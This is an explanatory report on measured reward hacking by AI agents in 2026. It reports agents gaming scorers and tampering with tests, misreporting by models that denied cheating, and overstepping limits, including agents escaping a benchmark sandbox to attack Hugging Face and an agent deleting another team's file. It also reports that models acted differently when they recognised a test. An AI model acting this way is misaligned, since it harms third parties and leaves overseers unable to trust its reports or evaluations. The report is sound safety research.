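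*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models learned to cheat when trained on many production environments that were vulnerable to cheating. Anthropic considers this a plausible proxy for a real training run without its usual effort to prevent and detect reward hacking, and says that the industry has no general solution to the problem.

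A benchmark gives weaker evidence about training, because its scorer usually played no part in setting the model's weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents were exploiting a programmed check, but the incident doesn't show which training rewards led to this behaviour.

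### How often current models cheat

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit it when asked. Rates of cheating vary widely between models and tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%.

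The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
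| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also covers behaviour other than deceiving a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

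Other tests give different rates for the same models. On a benchmark that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes as unfinished, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie in Gray Swan's test. A cheating rate also depends on what the agent has just seen, not only on how it was trained. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

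*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, classing 9.1% as sycophancy, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. These percentages are shares of complaints. They don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the number of uses that drew no complaint is unknown.

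System cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models, add some evidence from simulated work. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what such results show about other situations.

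That ability can change the measured rate substantially. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick test very tentative. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 points to the same difficulty. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits and found that treating the situation as a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
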